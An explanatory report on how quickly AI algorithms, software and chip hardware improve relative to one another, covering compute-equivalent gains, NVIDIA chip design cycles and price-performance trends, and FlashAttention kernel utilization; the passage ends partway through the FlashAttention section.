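# How fast AI algorithms, software and hardware improve relative to one another

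## What the three layers are and how their speed is measured

Advances in algorithms, software and hardware all improve AI systems, and it is useful to treat them as three layers. The algorithm layer consists of the methods for building and training a model: its architecture (the pattern of calculations inside it), the optimizer that adjusts the model during training, and the rest of the training recipe. The software layer consists of the programs that run a model's calculations on the chip. The hardware layer consists of the chips, their memory and packaging, and the links between them. Hooker observed in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that machine learning researchers tend to treat the three as separate choices.

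Forecasters compare the layers because each has different limits. Developing a better training method requires researchers' time and computing power for their experiments. Making a program faster takes engineers' time, and the chip's peak speed limits how fast any program can run. Making a faster chip requires factories, materials and a lot of money. A chip shortage or a fall in investment would therefore slow the three layers by different amounts. The comparison is also relevant to what happens if AI systems take over AI research. According to an essay in the newsletter of the research organization Epoch AI, the debate over runaway progress depends partly on how fast AI can improve without more computing power.

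### One matrix multiplication, from equation to chip

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. At each stage of the model, a table A of numbers that represent the text meets a table B of weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Each entry of the resulting table C combines one row of A with one column of B:

Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ × Bₖⱼ

If matrix A has M rows and K columns, and B has K rows and N columns, their product C has M × N entries, and each entry takes K multiplications and about K additions. The total is 2 × M × N × K floating-point operations (FLOP), the formula in NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*. When all three dimensions are 8,192, one matrix multiplication takes about 1.1 trillion FLOP. This count belongs to the algorithm layer because the choice of architecture, model size and length of training determines how many such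 multiplications are needed.

The researcher writes the multiplication as a single line in a framework such as PyTorch, a toolkit for defining and training models. The framework calls a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on the chip. On NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), that kernel often comes from cuBLAS, the company's library for matrix arithmetic. cuBLAS uses a rule of thumb to choose how to divide C into rectangular tiles, and the kernel assigns each tile to a block of threads. The block moves along the K dimension, and at each step it loads matching pieces of A and B, multiplies them and adds the result to its tile.

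Each block runs on one of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors. According to *BiLoCo* (2026), a multiprocessor contains two kinds of arithmetic unit: tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of matrices, and general-purpose CUDA cores, which handle operations such as additions and comparisons. Here the hardware layer determines the speed. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 guide *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives the peak speed of NVIDIA's H100 as about 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At that speed the example would take 1.1 milliseconds, but in practice H100s reach only 80–85% of their peak, so it takes 1.3 to 1.4 milliseconds.

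One formula holds all of this together:

time = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. Roughly, better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed, better software raises utilization and better hardware raises peak speed. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) similarly separates the "logical compute" that a model needs from the resources required to perform it, which depend on hardware, kernels and systems design.

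Utilization can drop for reasons unrelated to the equation. In an example from NVIDIA, an A100 GPU, which has 108 multiprocessors, runs a matrix multiplication that divides into exactly 108 tiles. Widening the matrix from 1,536 columns to 1,544 adds half a percent to the work but creates nine more tiles. These have to run in a second wave while most of the chip is idle, so the achieved speed roughly halves. The compiler can also lower utilization. *Insum* (2025) describes how PyTorch's compiler, TorchInductor, generated its own kernel for a multiplication that a programmer had written out as products and sums, and the kernel did not use the tensor cores.

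Memory also limits speed. If A has 128 rows instead of 8,192, an H100 needs about 17 microseconds to do the arithmetic at peak speed, but about 41 to move the tables between memory and the arithmetic units at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Utilization then can't exceed about 42%, and a chip with twice the peak FLOP/s but the same memory would finish no sooner. Peak FLOP/s alone is therefore a risky measure of hardware progress.

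### Cycle time, release interval and rate of improvement

"Faster" can mean at least three things. Cycle time is the time from starting work on an idea to having a tested result that can guide the next attempt. Release interval is the time between successive products. Rate of improvement is the factor by which a stated measure improves in a year.

A shorter cycle does not automatically mean a higher rate of improvement. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel written in a Python-based language that compiles 20 to 30 times faster than the traditional C++ approach. An engineer can therefore try more ideas in a week, but the kernel gets faster only if some of those ideas work.

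The release interval can be shorter than the cycle time when teams work in parallel. If a chip takes three years from first design to tested product, and a company runs three design teams whose starts are a year apart, customers see a new chip every year. But the company can fully apply lessons from this year's chip only to the design that starts now, which will take three years to become a tested product.

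To put unequal steps on one scale, convert them to annual factors. A gain of g per cycle of T years is

annual factor = g^(1/T)

and the time the measure takes to double, in years, is

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(annual factor)

A software team that makes its code 3% faster every two weeks makes it about 2.2 times as fast in a year (1.03^26). Chips that double in speed every two years become about 1.41 times as fast each year (2^(1/2)). Over a decade, the chips become 32 times as fast, while the software, if it could keep improving at that rate, would become more than 2,000 times as fast.

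A layer with a longer cycle can improve faster if its steps are large enough. Zadouri and colleagues give peak 16-bit speeds of 1 petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) for the H100 and 2.25 petaFLOP/s for its successor, the B200. If a step of that size took two years, hardware speed would grow by a factor of 1.5 a year. A software team that gained 1% every two weeks would complete 52 cycles in those two years, but its software's speed would grow by a factor of only 1.3 a year. The team would need to gain about 1.6% per cycle to match the hardware.

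| Gain per step | Time per step | Annual factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 weeks | 2.2 | 11 months |
| 1% | 2 weeks | 1.3 | 2.7 years |
| 2× | 2 years | 1.41 | 2 years |
| 2.25× | 2 years | 1.5 | 1.7 years |

In these formulas, T has to be the period over which the gain g built up. For one team working through one attempt after another, that is the cycle time. For the company with three chip teams, it is the release interval. If each year's chip is 1.3 times as fast as the last, the rate is 1.3 a year, and using the three-year cycle instead would wrongly give 1.09.

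The gain also has to be averaged over all attempts, including failures. If only one in ten two-week attempts yields the 3% gain, the annual factor falls from 2.2 to 1.08.

Improvement may also have a limit. A program that starts at 40% utilization can become at most 2.5 times as fast on the same chip with the same FLOP. At 3% every two weeks, it would reach that limit in about 14 months, and further gains would have to come from something other than higher utilization. A high annual factor for software, even a correct one, may therefore describe a short period of catching up with a new chip.

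### Compute-equivalent gain

Utilization and peak speed have natural units, but a better training method usually shows up as a better score, and ten points on one test may be worth far more than ten on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as the common currency. Compute here means the amount of calculation, in FLOP. Their recipe runs as follows:

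1. Train a model by the old method with compute C and record its performance.
2. Apply the new method at the same compute C and record the better performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match that better performance.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Suppose the old method scores 60% with 10^21 FLOP and the new one scores 70% with the same compute. If the old method would need 5 × 10^21 FLOP to score 70%, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues devised this measure for techniques applied after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. They caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not be worth five times the compute overall. More training tends to improve performance on nearly every task, whereas a calculator mainly helps with arithmetic.

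One can also measure the gain in the other direction, by how little compute the new method needs to match the old method's result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain this way, as a function f of compute. If the old method uses compute C, the new one matches it with C/f(C). The direction makes no difference when f is constant, but often it is not. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM (long short-term memory) network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an undemanding level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

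Such a scale-dependent gain complicates any statement about speed. Suppose a new method has a gain of 5 at the level of a 2020 model and 10 at the level of a 2024 model. Recreating the 2020 model now takes a fifth of the compute, while matching the 2024 model with the old method would take 10 times the compute. Over four years, the first measure gives a gain of 1.5 times a year and the second gives 1.8. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* notes that people often conflate these two measures. It also warns that the choice of performance level matters, citing a study of image recognition in which the estimated time for the required compute to halve varied about tenfold with the threshold.

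The reference method matters at least as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of their weights for each piece of text, with each model using more compute than the last. The gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The algorithm is the same throughout the series, and the advantage over the LSTM grows only because the models use more compute. An annual rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little without the reference method, the performance level and the compute.

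Scale-dependence also makes some algorithmic progress depend on hardware. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates advances that help at any scale from "compute-dependent" ones, which may help little, or even do harm, until compute increases. A limit on chips would hold back only the compute-dependent advances.

### Where comparisons go wrong

Sources define the layers differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts software as part of compute and treats data as a separate driver of progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) defines algorithmic progress as all technical progress outside hardware, so a faster kernel counts as algorithmic. In the Epoch AI essay, "software progress" means better algorithms and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites improvements of about 1.3 times a year for hardware and about 3 times a year for algorithms,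 but the algorithms figure may not be comparable with those from other sources because it depends on what is counted as algorithmic.

Even with agreed definitions, some gains belong to more than one layer. Low-precision number formats are probably the easiest to misread. A chip can multiply faster if it uses fewer bits for each number. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 4-bit format in which each number can take only fifteen values, with a shared scale factor for every sixteen numbers. On the GB200, which belongs to the same Blackwell generation as the B200, 4-bit arithmetic runs four times as fast as 16-bit. The measured hardware gain from an H100 to a Blackwell chip is 2.25 times if both use 16 bits, but 9 times if the Blackwell chip uses 4 bits instead. Over two years, those gains would be 1.5 and 3 times a year, respectively.

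The extra factor of four depends on software and training methods as well as the chip. In NVIDIA's experiments, training broke down when all the linear layers (the parts of the model that multiply by weights) used 4-bit numbers. The team kept 16% of these layers at 16 bits, spread out extreme values with a mathematical transform and rounded some numbers up or down at random to avoid a consistent bias. NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library supports the format. With these methods, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) scored 62.58% on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, against 62.62% for an 8-bit version. This is good evidence that the format can work at scale. But the study was mainly about accuracy, so it provides little evidence of how much time the format saves over a whole training run. A fair comparison of chips holds the number format fixed and reports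 the effect of changing the format separately, as a joint gain.

Attention kernels fall between software and algorithm. Attention, the operation by which a Transformer relates each token to the others, consists of two matrix multiplications with a softmax between them. The softmax uses exponentials to turn scores into proportions. The first FlashAttention kernel avoided writing the intermediate tables to the GPU's main memory and reading them back. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, this saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count. The kernel's compute-equivalent gain is therefore 1, and a study that counts only FLOP will miss the improvement.

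FlashAttention-4 changes more of the mathematics. NVIDIA had doubled the speed of the tensor cores from the H100 to the B200 but left the exponential unit as it was. Zadouri and colleagues calculated that for a typical tile on a B200, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 clock cycles, whereas the same matrix work would take 2,048 on an H100. They therefore computed some of the exponentials by polynomial approximation on other units and skipped unnecessary rescaling steps. The kernel reached 71% utilization and ran up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's cuDNN library. For comparing layers, it makes more sense to count this as software, because the model's architecture and training recipe stay the same, although one could also call it a new algorithm, as the paper does. A reasonable rule is that a change belongs to the algorithm layer if it alters what the model computes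 or how much training it needs, and to the software layer if it makes essentially the same calculation finish sooner.

Training data is harder to assign to a layer, because better data reduces the compute a model needs, just as a better architecture does. The Epoch AI essay suggests that most of the recent gains may come from data, but expresses doubt that the numbers add up. In the estimates that Gundlach and colleagues collected, most historical web datasets are within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, while one newer dataset has a claimed tenfold gain. These gains are hard to measure because the usual score, how well a model predicts text, depends on which text is used. When a study cannot separate data selection from the training method, both have to be counted in the algorithm layer. Isolating the contribution of architecture and optimizer requires experiments that train every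 model on the same data, as Gundlach and colleagues did when they compared LSTMs and Transformers.

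## How long a chip generation takes and how much it gains

Designing an advanced AI chip typically takes three to four years, and manufacturing and testing it adds months. NVIDIA still releases a new AI chip about once a year, because it works on several at the same time. Peak performance per dollar has recently grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Other estimates of hardware progress range from less than 1.1 to almost 2.4 a year, mostly because they measure different things.

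### From first plan to installed rack

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip-design software, lists thirteen stages from planning to volume production. Architects first set targets for speed, power use and cost, and decide the size of the matrix units and the amount of memory bandwidth. Other engineers then describe the chip in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves at every tick of the chip's clock. In most large designs only 20–30% of this code is new, and the company reuses or licenses the rest.

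Verification means checking that the RTL does what the architects intended. Engineers simulate the chip with millions of random inputs, and for some blocks they prove mathematically that a rule always holds. Verification can take up to 70% of the project's effort, depending on the design. According to Wong and colleagues, about 90% of the test cases take little time, while the remaining 10% can require weeks of specially written tests. Once no serious bugs remain, the team freezes the RTL.

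In physical design, software translates the RTL into logic gates, places the gates on the chip and wires them together. If a signal arrives too late, engineers rearrange the layout or go back and change the RTL. After final checks, they send the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out.

Synopsys' *Creating an AI Accelerator Chip in 18 Months with Neuchips* says that a 400-square-millimeter AI chip would typically take more than 100 engineers three to four years to bring to tape-out. The chip company Neuchips did it in 18 months with about 30. Synopsys sells the design software that Neuchips used, so it has a reason to make the contrast look large. The Neuchips design was specialized for recommendation systems and had less than half the area of the largest single chip a lithography machine can print, 26 by 33 millimeters. NVIDIA's data center chips are often close to that limit.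 It seems best to treat 18 months as roughly the fastest possible time for a modest design.

After tape-out, the factory makes a set of masks and builds the chips layer by layer on silicon wafers. Wong and colleagues give 8–12 weeks from tape-out to the first chips, and three to four months for fabrication in general. Customers can pay for priority and save several weeks. Packaging then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

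Testing starts when the first packaged chips arrive. Engineers look for faults, try to work around them in firmware, and run chips at high temperature, usually for 72 to 168 hours, to weed out those that would fail early. The first version, called A0, rarely goes into production. Small corrections change some of the metal wiring, while large ones send the chip back through design, verification and layout, and usually require a complete new set of masks. Intel's Sapphire Rapids processor, which was years late, got as far as version E5. Synopsys' *Mastering AI Chip Complexity* (2025) reports that at least 58% of application-specific chips needed a second tape-out in 2024. That figure covers many kinds of chip, so the share for large AI chips may differ.

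Production and installation come last, and NVIDIA is working to shorten both. In *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, 박 (2026) reported from an NVIDIA conference that the company took only one month to get from its first production rack of the new Vera Rubin system to deliveries. NVIDIA also plans to sell containers that each hold seven preassembled racks. The company says these could cut installation from about six months to as little as 14 days if the site is ready.

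| Stage | Typical duration | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, RTL, verification and physical design | 3–4 years together; 18 months in a fast, modest project | Very little at the start; the final layout waits for frozen RTL |
| Wafer fabrication | 2–4 months | The finished layout |
| Packaging and testing | 3–7 days for the heat test; fault-finding varies | Finished wafers |
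| Second tape-out, if necessary | Repair time plus another 2–4 months of fabrication | Test results |
| Volume production | 1 month from first production rack to deliveries (Vera Rubin) | A version that passes its tests |
| Installation | About 6 months; as little as 14 days in NVIDIA's plan | Delivered racks; builders can prepare the site earlier |

With one major correction, the fast project would take about 22 months, including 18 months of design and two factory rounds of two months each. The slow project would take more than four and a half years, including four years of design and two factory rounds of four months each. Neither total includes the time to find and repair the fault.

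The design stages overlap heavily. Engineers verify parts of the RTL while colleagues are still writing others. Software teams load the RTL onto emulators, large arrays of programmable chips that run about 1,000 times faster than ordinary simulation, and can boot an operating system months before the first silicon arrives. Chip designers also begin before the manufacturing process is finished. Early customers of Intel's 18A process had a preliminary design kit in September 2022. Intel issued the final kit in July 2024 and launched its own first 18A processors in January 2026, 40 months after the preliminary kit.

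The steps from layout to wafers to measurements to corrected layout can't overlap in this way, because engineers can't measure a chip before the factory makes it, and new masks can only fix faults that someone has already found. Harvard Edge's *Week 11 Part 1* (2024), a set of course notes on chip design, estimates that each iteration takes months and costs millions of dollars.

### Why a new chip comes out every year

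NVIDIA introduced its Ampere architecture in 2020, Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. In May 2024 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, announced a "one-year rhythm", as TweakTown's *NVIDIA will now release new GPU architecture every year* reported. NVIDIA released Blackwell Ultra, an improved version of Blackwell, in 2025. Racks of the next architecture, Rubin, reached customers in the second half of 2026, though the article's headline had given 2025. NVIDIA therefore releases a better product about every year but still takes about two years to replace the architecture. *Mastering AI Chip Complexity* describes a similar change across the industry, from intervals of 18–24 months to 12.

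Overlapping projects make this possible, as in the company with three design teams. Wong and colleagues explain that chip companies set strict completion deadlines so that engineers can move to the next project. Huang was promising a successor before Blackwell had shipped, and it arrived more than two years after he did so. In-between versions also help, because they keep most of a design that already works. Blackwell Ultra's B300 has 270 gigabytes of memory, compared with 192 for the B200, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

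Rubin is in volume production. On November 17, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it had shipped the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs. Rubin earned $20 billion in its first quarter, which ended on October 25 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). This was about 19% of NVIDIA's data center revenue. By December 1, the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks, or 72,000 GPUs, a month, according to 박.

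How quickly production will grow is less clear. EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) reports that the bank Nomura cut its 2026 estimate for Rubin-family chips by 19%, to 1.63 million, because of production constraints. At 72,000 GPUs a month, 1.63 million would take almost two years, so Nomura is probably counting chips at an earlier stage than finished racks. The next step is also in some doubt. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted in July that NVIDIA had said its roadmap was intact but had not addressed a rumor that its Kyber NVL144 racks would slip from 2027 to 2028. In November NVIDIA again said the roadmap was on track.

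### What a dollar buys

For anyone with a fixed budget, the useful measure is price-performance, the calculation per second that one dollar of hardware buys. The best recent series comes from Epoch AI, which in 2026 estimated the sales and prices of 24 AI chips for each quarter from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter it calculated

performance per dollar = Σ (peak performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

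where the sums run over all chips. A chip therefore counts in proportion to the money that buyers spent on it. To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars.

The fitted trend is for price-performance to grow 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, which doubles it every 1.7 years. But growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, and then price-performance roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

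The jump came from a shift in spending to Blackwell chips, which made up 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 72% in the third quarter of 2025. Over those nine months, the average score for all chips rose from about 1.3 to 2.3, where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1. In the last quarter of 2025, with most of the switch complete, the average rose by only 2–3%. The Blackwell GB200's own score rose from 1.72 in late 2024 to 1.76 a year later, but only because of the inflation adjustment, since Epoch AI holds the chip's price constant.

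An annual rate from this series is therefore an average over steps, and a rate measured over less than one full generation can be far too high or too low. The series also ends before Rubin. Growth may be slow in the first half of 2026 and then jump again as Rubin takes a larger share of spending, but the size of the jump depends on price. Shilov reports that rising costs have led NVIDIA to revise its pricing strategy for its 2028 fiscal year. If that means higher prices, buyers will get less of the gain.

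### Speed has outrun memory

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data center GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each measure, giving every model the same weight regardless of how much buyers spent on it. Peak 16-bit arithmetic speed grew by 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Memory size doubled every 3.29 years, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, doubled every 3.41 years. Over a decade, these rates would make a chip about 127 times as fast at arithmetic but only about 8 times as fast at moving data to and from memory.

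NVIDIA began using HBM in 2016, which helped increase bandwidth. Among GPUs with HBM, bandwidth has grown by about 27% a year, still less than half the growth rate of 16-bit speed. NVIDIA also added hardware support for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, which together raised 16-bit speed by roughly a factor of ten. These were one-time gains, so a forecast that extends the 62% annual growth in 16-bit speed assumes that something equally large will replace them.

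The effect of slow memory depends on the program. The multiplication with 128 rows from the previous section needs 17 microseconds of arithmetic on an H100 but 41 microseconds of data movement. If peak speed doubles over 1.43 years, bandwidth grows by a factor of 1.34 in the same time. The arithmetic would then take about 9 microseconds and the data movement about 31. The program would run 1.34 times as fast, and its highest possible utilization would fall from 42% to 28%. A multiplication with 8,192 rows, where arithmetic takes most of the time, would run nearly twice as fast.

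Prices rose as well, by about 15% a year, so 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 41% a year. The speed of each year's best GPU grew faster, by 69% a year, but its price also rose faster, by 23%. Speed per dollar for these top GPUs grew by about 38% a year, far less than their speed and slightly less than speed per dollar across the whole range.

### Why estimates differ

Epoch AI adjusted its 49% figure for inflation, but Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust their 41%. Without the adjustment, Epoch AI's rate falls to 45%, which narrows the gap. Del Sozzo and colleagues' series also covers 18 years and one company, while Epoch AI's covers three years and several companies.

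The choice of chips can matter much more than this. In earlier studies, Epoch AI estimated that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62%. The Epoch AI studies covered about 170 devices, including many that few AI developers use, and treated tensor cores separately from ordinary arithmetic units. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for combining them because both share the limited space on a chip. That seems right for AI work, where a buyer will use whichever unit is faster. But the combined growth rate includes the gain from introducing tensor cores, so it is better as a description of the past than as a forecast.

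In an older dataset of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, Epoch AI found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For GPUs that machine learning researchers used, it doubled every 2.07 years. Epoch AI suspected that part of this difference came from laboratories moving to better GPUs over time. The same caution applies to its newer series, which is weighted by spending and so can improve when buyers choose better chips, even if the chips on sale do not.

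Prices are another source of disagreement. Epoch AI uses the purchase price of the accelerator alone, without the rest of the server, electricity or the building. Companies that rent chips pay prices that move with supply and demand and can rise even while new chips become better value. Google and Amazon mostly keep the chips they design, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturers. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e scored 5.88 at the end of 2025, against 2.33 for NVIDIA's GB300. Much of that gap may come from NVIDIA's gross margin, which is about 75%, meaning its costs are roughly a quarter of its revenue. If that ratio held for the GB300, it would score about 9 at cost, more than the TPU.

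Both studies use peak speed, which real programs do not reach. NVIDIA's published figures assume a boost clock that a chip can sustain only for a short time. Using peak speed has little effect on an estimate of growth if programs reach the same fraction of it on old and new chips, but that fraction may change. If it falls from 80% on an old chip to 60% on a new one, a 2.25-fold gain in peak speed becomes a 1.7-fold gain in practice.

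Whole-system claims can differ from peak speed in the other direction. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that the new rack produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its Grace Blackwell predecessor, at about a tenth of the cost per token. A tenfold gain over two years would be 3.2 times a year. Some customers may get this gain, but the figure comes from the seller, and it also depends on memory, the links between chips, number formats, software and the model that is running, so it is not a rate for the hardware layer alone.

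### Huang's law and number formats

The fastest well-known rate is Huang's law, named after Jensen Huang. In its original form, GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, or about 1.9-fold a year. In 2024, NVIDIA presented a version that put the gain at a claimed thousandfold in eight years, or about 2.4-fold a year.

Del Sozzo and colleagues looked at what this version compares. It starts with the P100 of 2016, which performs 19 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. It ends with the Blackwell B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers and "sparsity", a feature that doubles the peak speed if at least two of every four values in a table are zero. The gain splits into three factors:

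- Going from 16 bits to 4 multiplies the speed by 4.
- Counting sparsity multiplies it by 2.
- The remaining factor, about 130, is the gain in ordinary 16-bit speed.

A 130-fold increase in eight years is a factor of 1.84 a year. That is still well above the factor of 1.62 a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for all data center GPUs, partly because the period starts just before tensor cores arrived and the figure covers only NVIDIA's flagship chips.

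NVIDIA's NVFP4 experiments showed that developers can train models with 4-bit numbers, but gains from shorter formats cannot continue for long. Going from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings, and two more would leave one bit. A forecast of 2.38 times a year therefore depends on number formats continuing to shrink.

Epoch AI's adjustment for bits removes most of this distortion, but probably not all of it. Halving the bits usually doubles a chip's speed, so its score stays the same. But the B300 is 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so its score is about 1.6 times as high with 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300, from the same generation, has roughly 200 times the performance of a P100 and 37 times the price-performance. The factor of 200 is consistent only with the 4-bit speed. A 37-fold gain in price-performance over nine years works out to 1.49 times a year,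 but it would be about 1.4 times a year with the 8-bit speed.

### How to choose a hardware rate

The right rate depends on what the question holds fixed. A workable procedure is:

1. Find the scarce resource. If money is limited, use performance per dollar. If power is limited, use performance per watt. If the number of chips is limited, for example by export controls, use performance per chip.
2. Check whether arithmetic or memory limits the program. If data movement takes longer than arithmetic, use the growth of bandwidth.
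3. Keep the number format fixed and leave out sparsity, unless the program can use it.
4. Match the chips and the price to the buyer. A laboratory that rents NVIDIA GPUs shouldn't use a rate that includes Google's chips at cost.
5. Use a period that covers at least one complete change of generation, and give the range as well as the central figure.
6. Convert peak speed to achieved speed if utilization differs between the old and new chips.

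| What the question is about | Measure | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on a typical NVIDIA data center GPU | Peak 16-bit speed, 2007–2025 | 1.62 |
| Arithmetic on the best GPU of each year | Peak 16-bit speed, 2007–2025 | 1.69 |
| Programs that wait for memory | Bandwidth per GPU, 2007–2025 | 1.23 |
| A limited power supply | 16-bit speed per watt, best GPUs, 2007–2025 | 1.55 |
| What buyers got for their money recently | Bit-adjusted peak performance per dollar, 2023–2025 | 1.49 (1.36–1.66) |
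| A fixed budget over the long run | 16-bit speed per dollar, 2007–2025 | 1.41 |
| A fixed budget and programs that wait for memory | Bandwidth per dollar, 2007–2025 | 1.08 |

If a laboratory spends the same amount on NVIDIA GPUs every year, its money will buy 2.8 times as much 16-bit calculation three years from now at the long-run rate, 3.3 times as much at Epoch AI's recent rate (with a range from 2.5 to 4.6), and more than 13 times as much under Huang's law. But if the laboratory's programs spend most of their time waiting for memory, the same budget would make them only about 1.25 times as fast.

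## How fast the software between models and chips improves

In about six months, newer software made the same NVIDIA system 1.2 to 2.8 times as fast, depending on the test. Gains of this size can't continue for long on one chip, because the chip's peak speed limits them. In the best-documented case, the attention kernel, engineers have raised utilization to 70–75% on each of three chip generations, but they have had to optimize the kernel again for each new chip.

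### What better software can gain

With a fixed model and fixed chips, engineers can keep the arithmetic units busier, move less data, use fewer bits per number or divide the work better among chips. A program's running time on one chip has a lower bound:

time ≥ the larger of (FLOP ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Keeping the units busier brings the actual time closer to this bound. Moving less data lowers the second term, which speeds up programs limited by memory bandwidth. Shorter number formats can lower both terms, but only if the chip supports the format and the model stays accurate enough despite the rounding. Dividing work evenly matters because a group of chips finishes only when its slowest chip does. If one chip out of eight gets twice as much work as the others, the other seven are idle half the time.

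With the number format and the FLOP count fixed, the possible gain from higher utilization is easy to calculate:

speedup = new utilization ÷ old utilization

Software that raises a chip from 35% to 70% of its peak speed doubles how fast a program runs. From 70%, a perfect program would be only 1.43 times faster. Large matrix multiplications reach 80–90% in practice, so a realistic limit is probably closer to 1.2 times.

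A faster kernel also speeds up only its own part of a program. If attention takes a share p of the running time and a new kernel makes it s times as fast, the whole program becomes 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s) times as fast. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) described an attention kernel about twice as fast as its predecessor. With it, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained 29% faster on texts of about 8,000 tokens, but only 4% faster on texts of 2,000. If the kernel was exactly twice as fast in both cases, attention had taken about 45% of the running time for the long texts and 7% for the short ones.

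Utilization figures also depend on how people count FLOP. Dao reports 72% for training a 2.7-billion-parameter model on long texts. A language model relates each token only to earlier ones, so about half the attention operations in that count are unnecessary. If the model has the same shape as GPT-3's 2.7-billion-parameter version, leaving them out would lower the figure to roughly 60%.

### How FlashAttention avoids the large tables

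Attention gives each token a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score. The softmax turns these scores into proportions, and the output is an average of the values weighted by those proportions.

For N tokens this produces an N × N table of scores. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a test with 1,024 tokens per text, 64 texts and 16 attention heads (parallel copies of the operation). Each head needed a separate table for each text, which makes about 1.07 billion scores in total, or 2.1 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The A100's fast on-chip memory holds only about 20 megabytes. A standard program therefore writes the scores to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes out the proportions and reads those back for the second multiplication.

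FlashAttention never writes the full table. In the form that version 2 uses, the steps are:

1. Load a block of queries, and a block of keys and values, into fast memory.
2. Calculate the scores for these blocks only.
3. For each query, update three running results: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the weighted sum of the values.
4. Discard the scores and load the next block of keys and values.
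5. After the last block, divide the weighted sum by ℓ and write the result to main memory.

The difficulty is that softmax needs the whole row. To keep the exponentials from becoming too large, programs subtract the row's largest score from every score, and a later block may contain a larger one. When the maximum rises from m to m′, the kernel corrects the old sum and adds the new terms:

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) × ℓ + Σ e^(s − m′)

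where s runs over the scores in the new block. The weighted sum of values gets the same correction. Suppose a row has two scores, 1 and 3, in separate blocks. After the first block, m is 1 and ℓ is 1. After the second, m is 3 and ℓ is e^(−2) + 1, or about 1.135. The proportions are then 0.135/1.135 = 0.12 and 1/1.135 = 0.88, exactly what softmax gives for the full row.

Training uses the scores a second time, to calculate how to adjust the weights. FlashAttention recalculates them instead of storing them. In the test on an A100, this raised the amount of arithmetic by 13%, from 66.6 to 75.2 billion FLOP. But it cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the kernel's running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, a 5.7-fold speedup.

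### Each new chip reopens the gap

The first FlashAttention still reached only 25–40% of the A100's peak speed. Dao found that it spent too much time on operations outside the matrix multiplications, each of which takes that chip about 16 times as long as an operation inside them. Version 2 reached 50–73% by doing fewer of these slower operations, spreading long texts over more multiprocessors and regrouping the threads so that they exchanged fewer intermediate results.

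Dao then ran the same code on an H100. The H100's peak speed is 3.2 times the A100's, but the kernel's best speed rose only from 230 to 335 trillion FLOP/s, a factor of 1.5. Utilization fell from 73% to about 34%.

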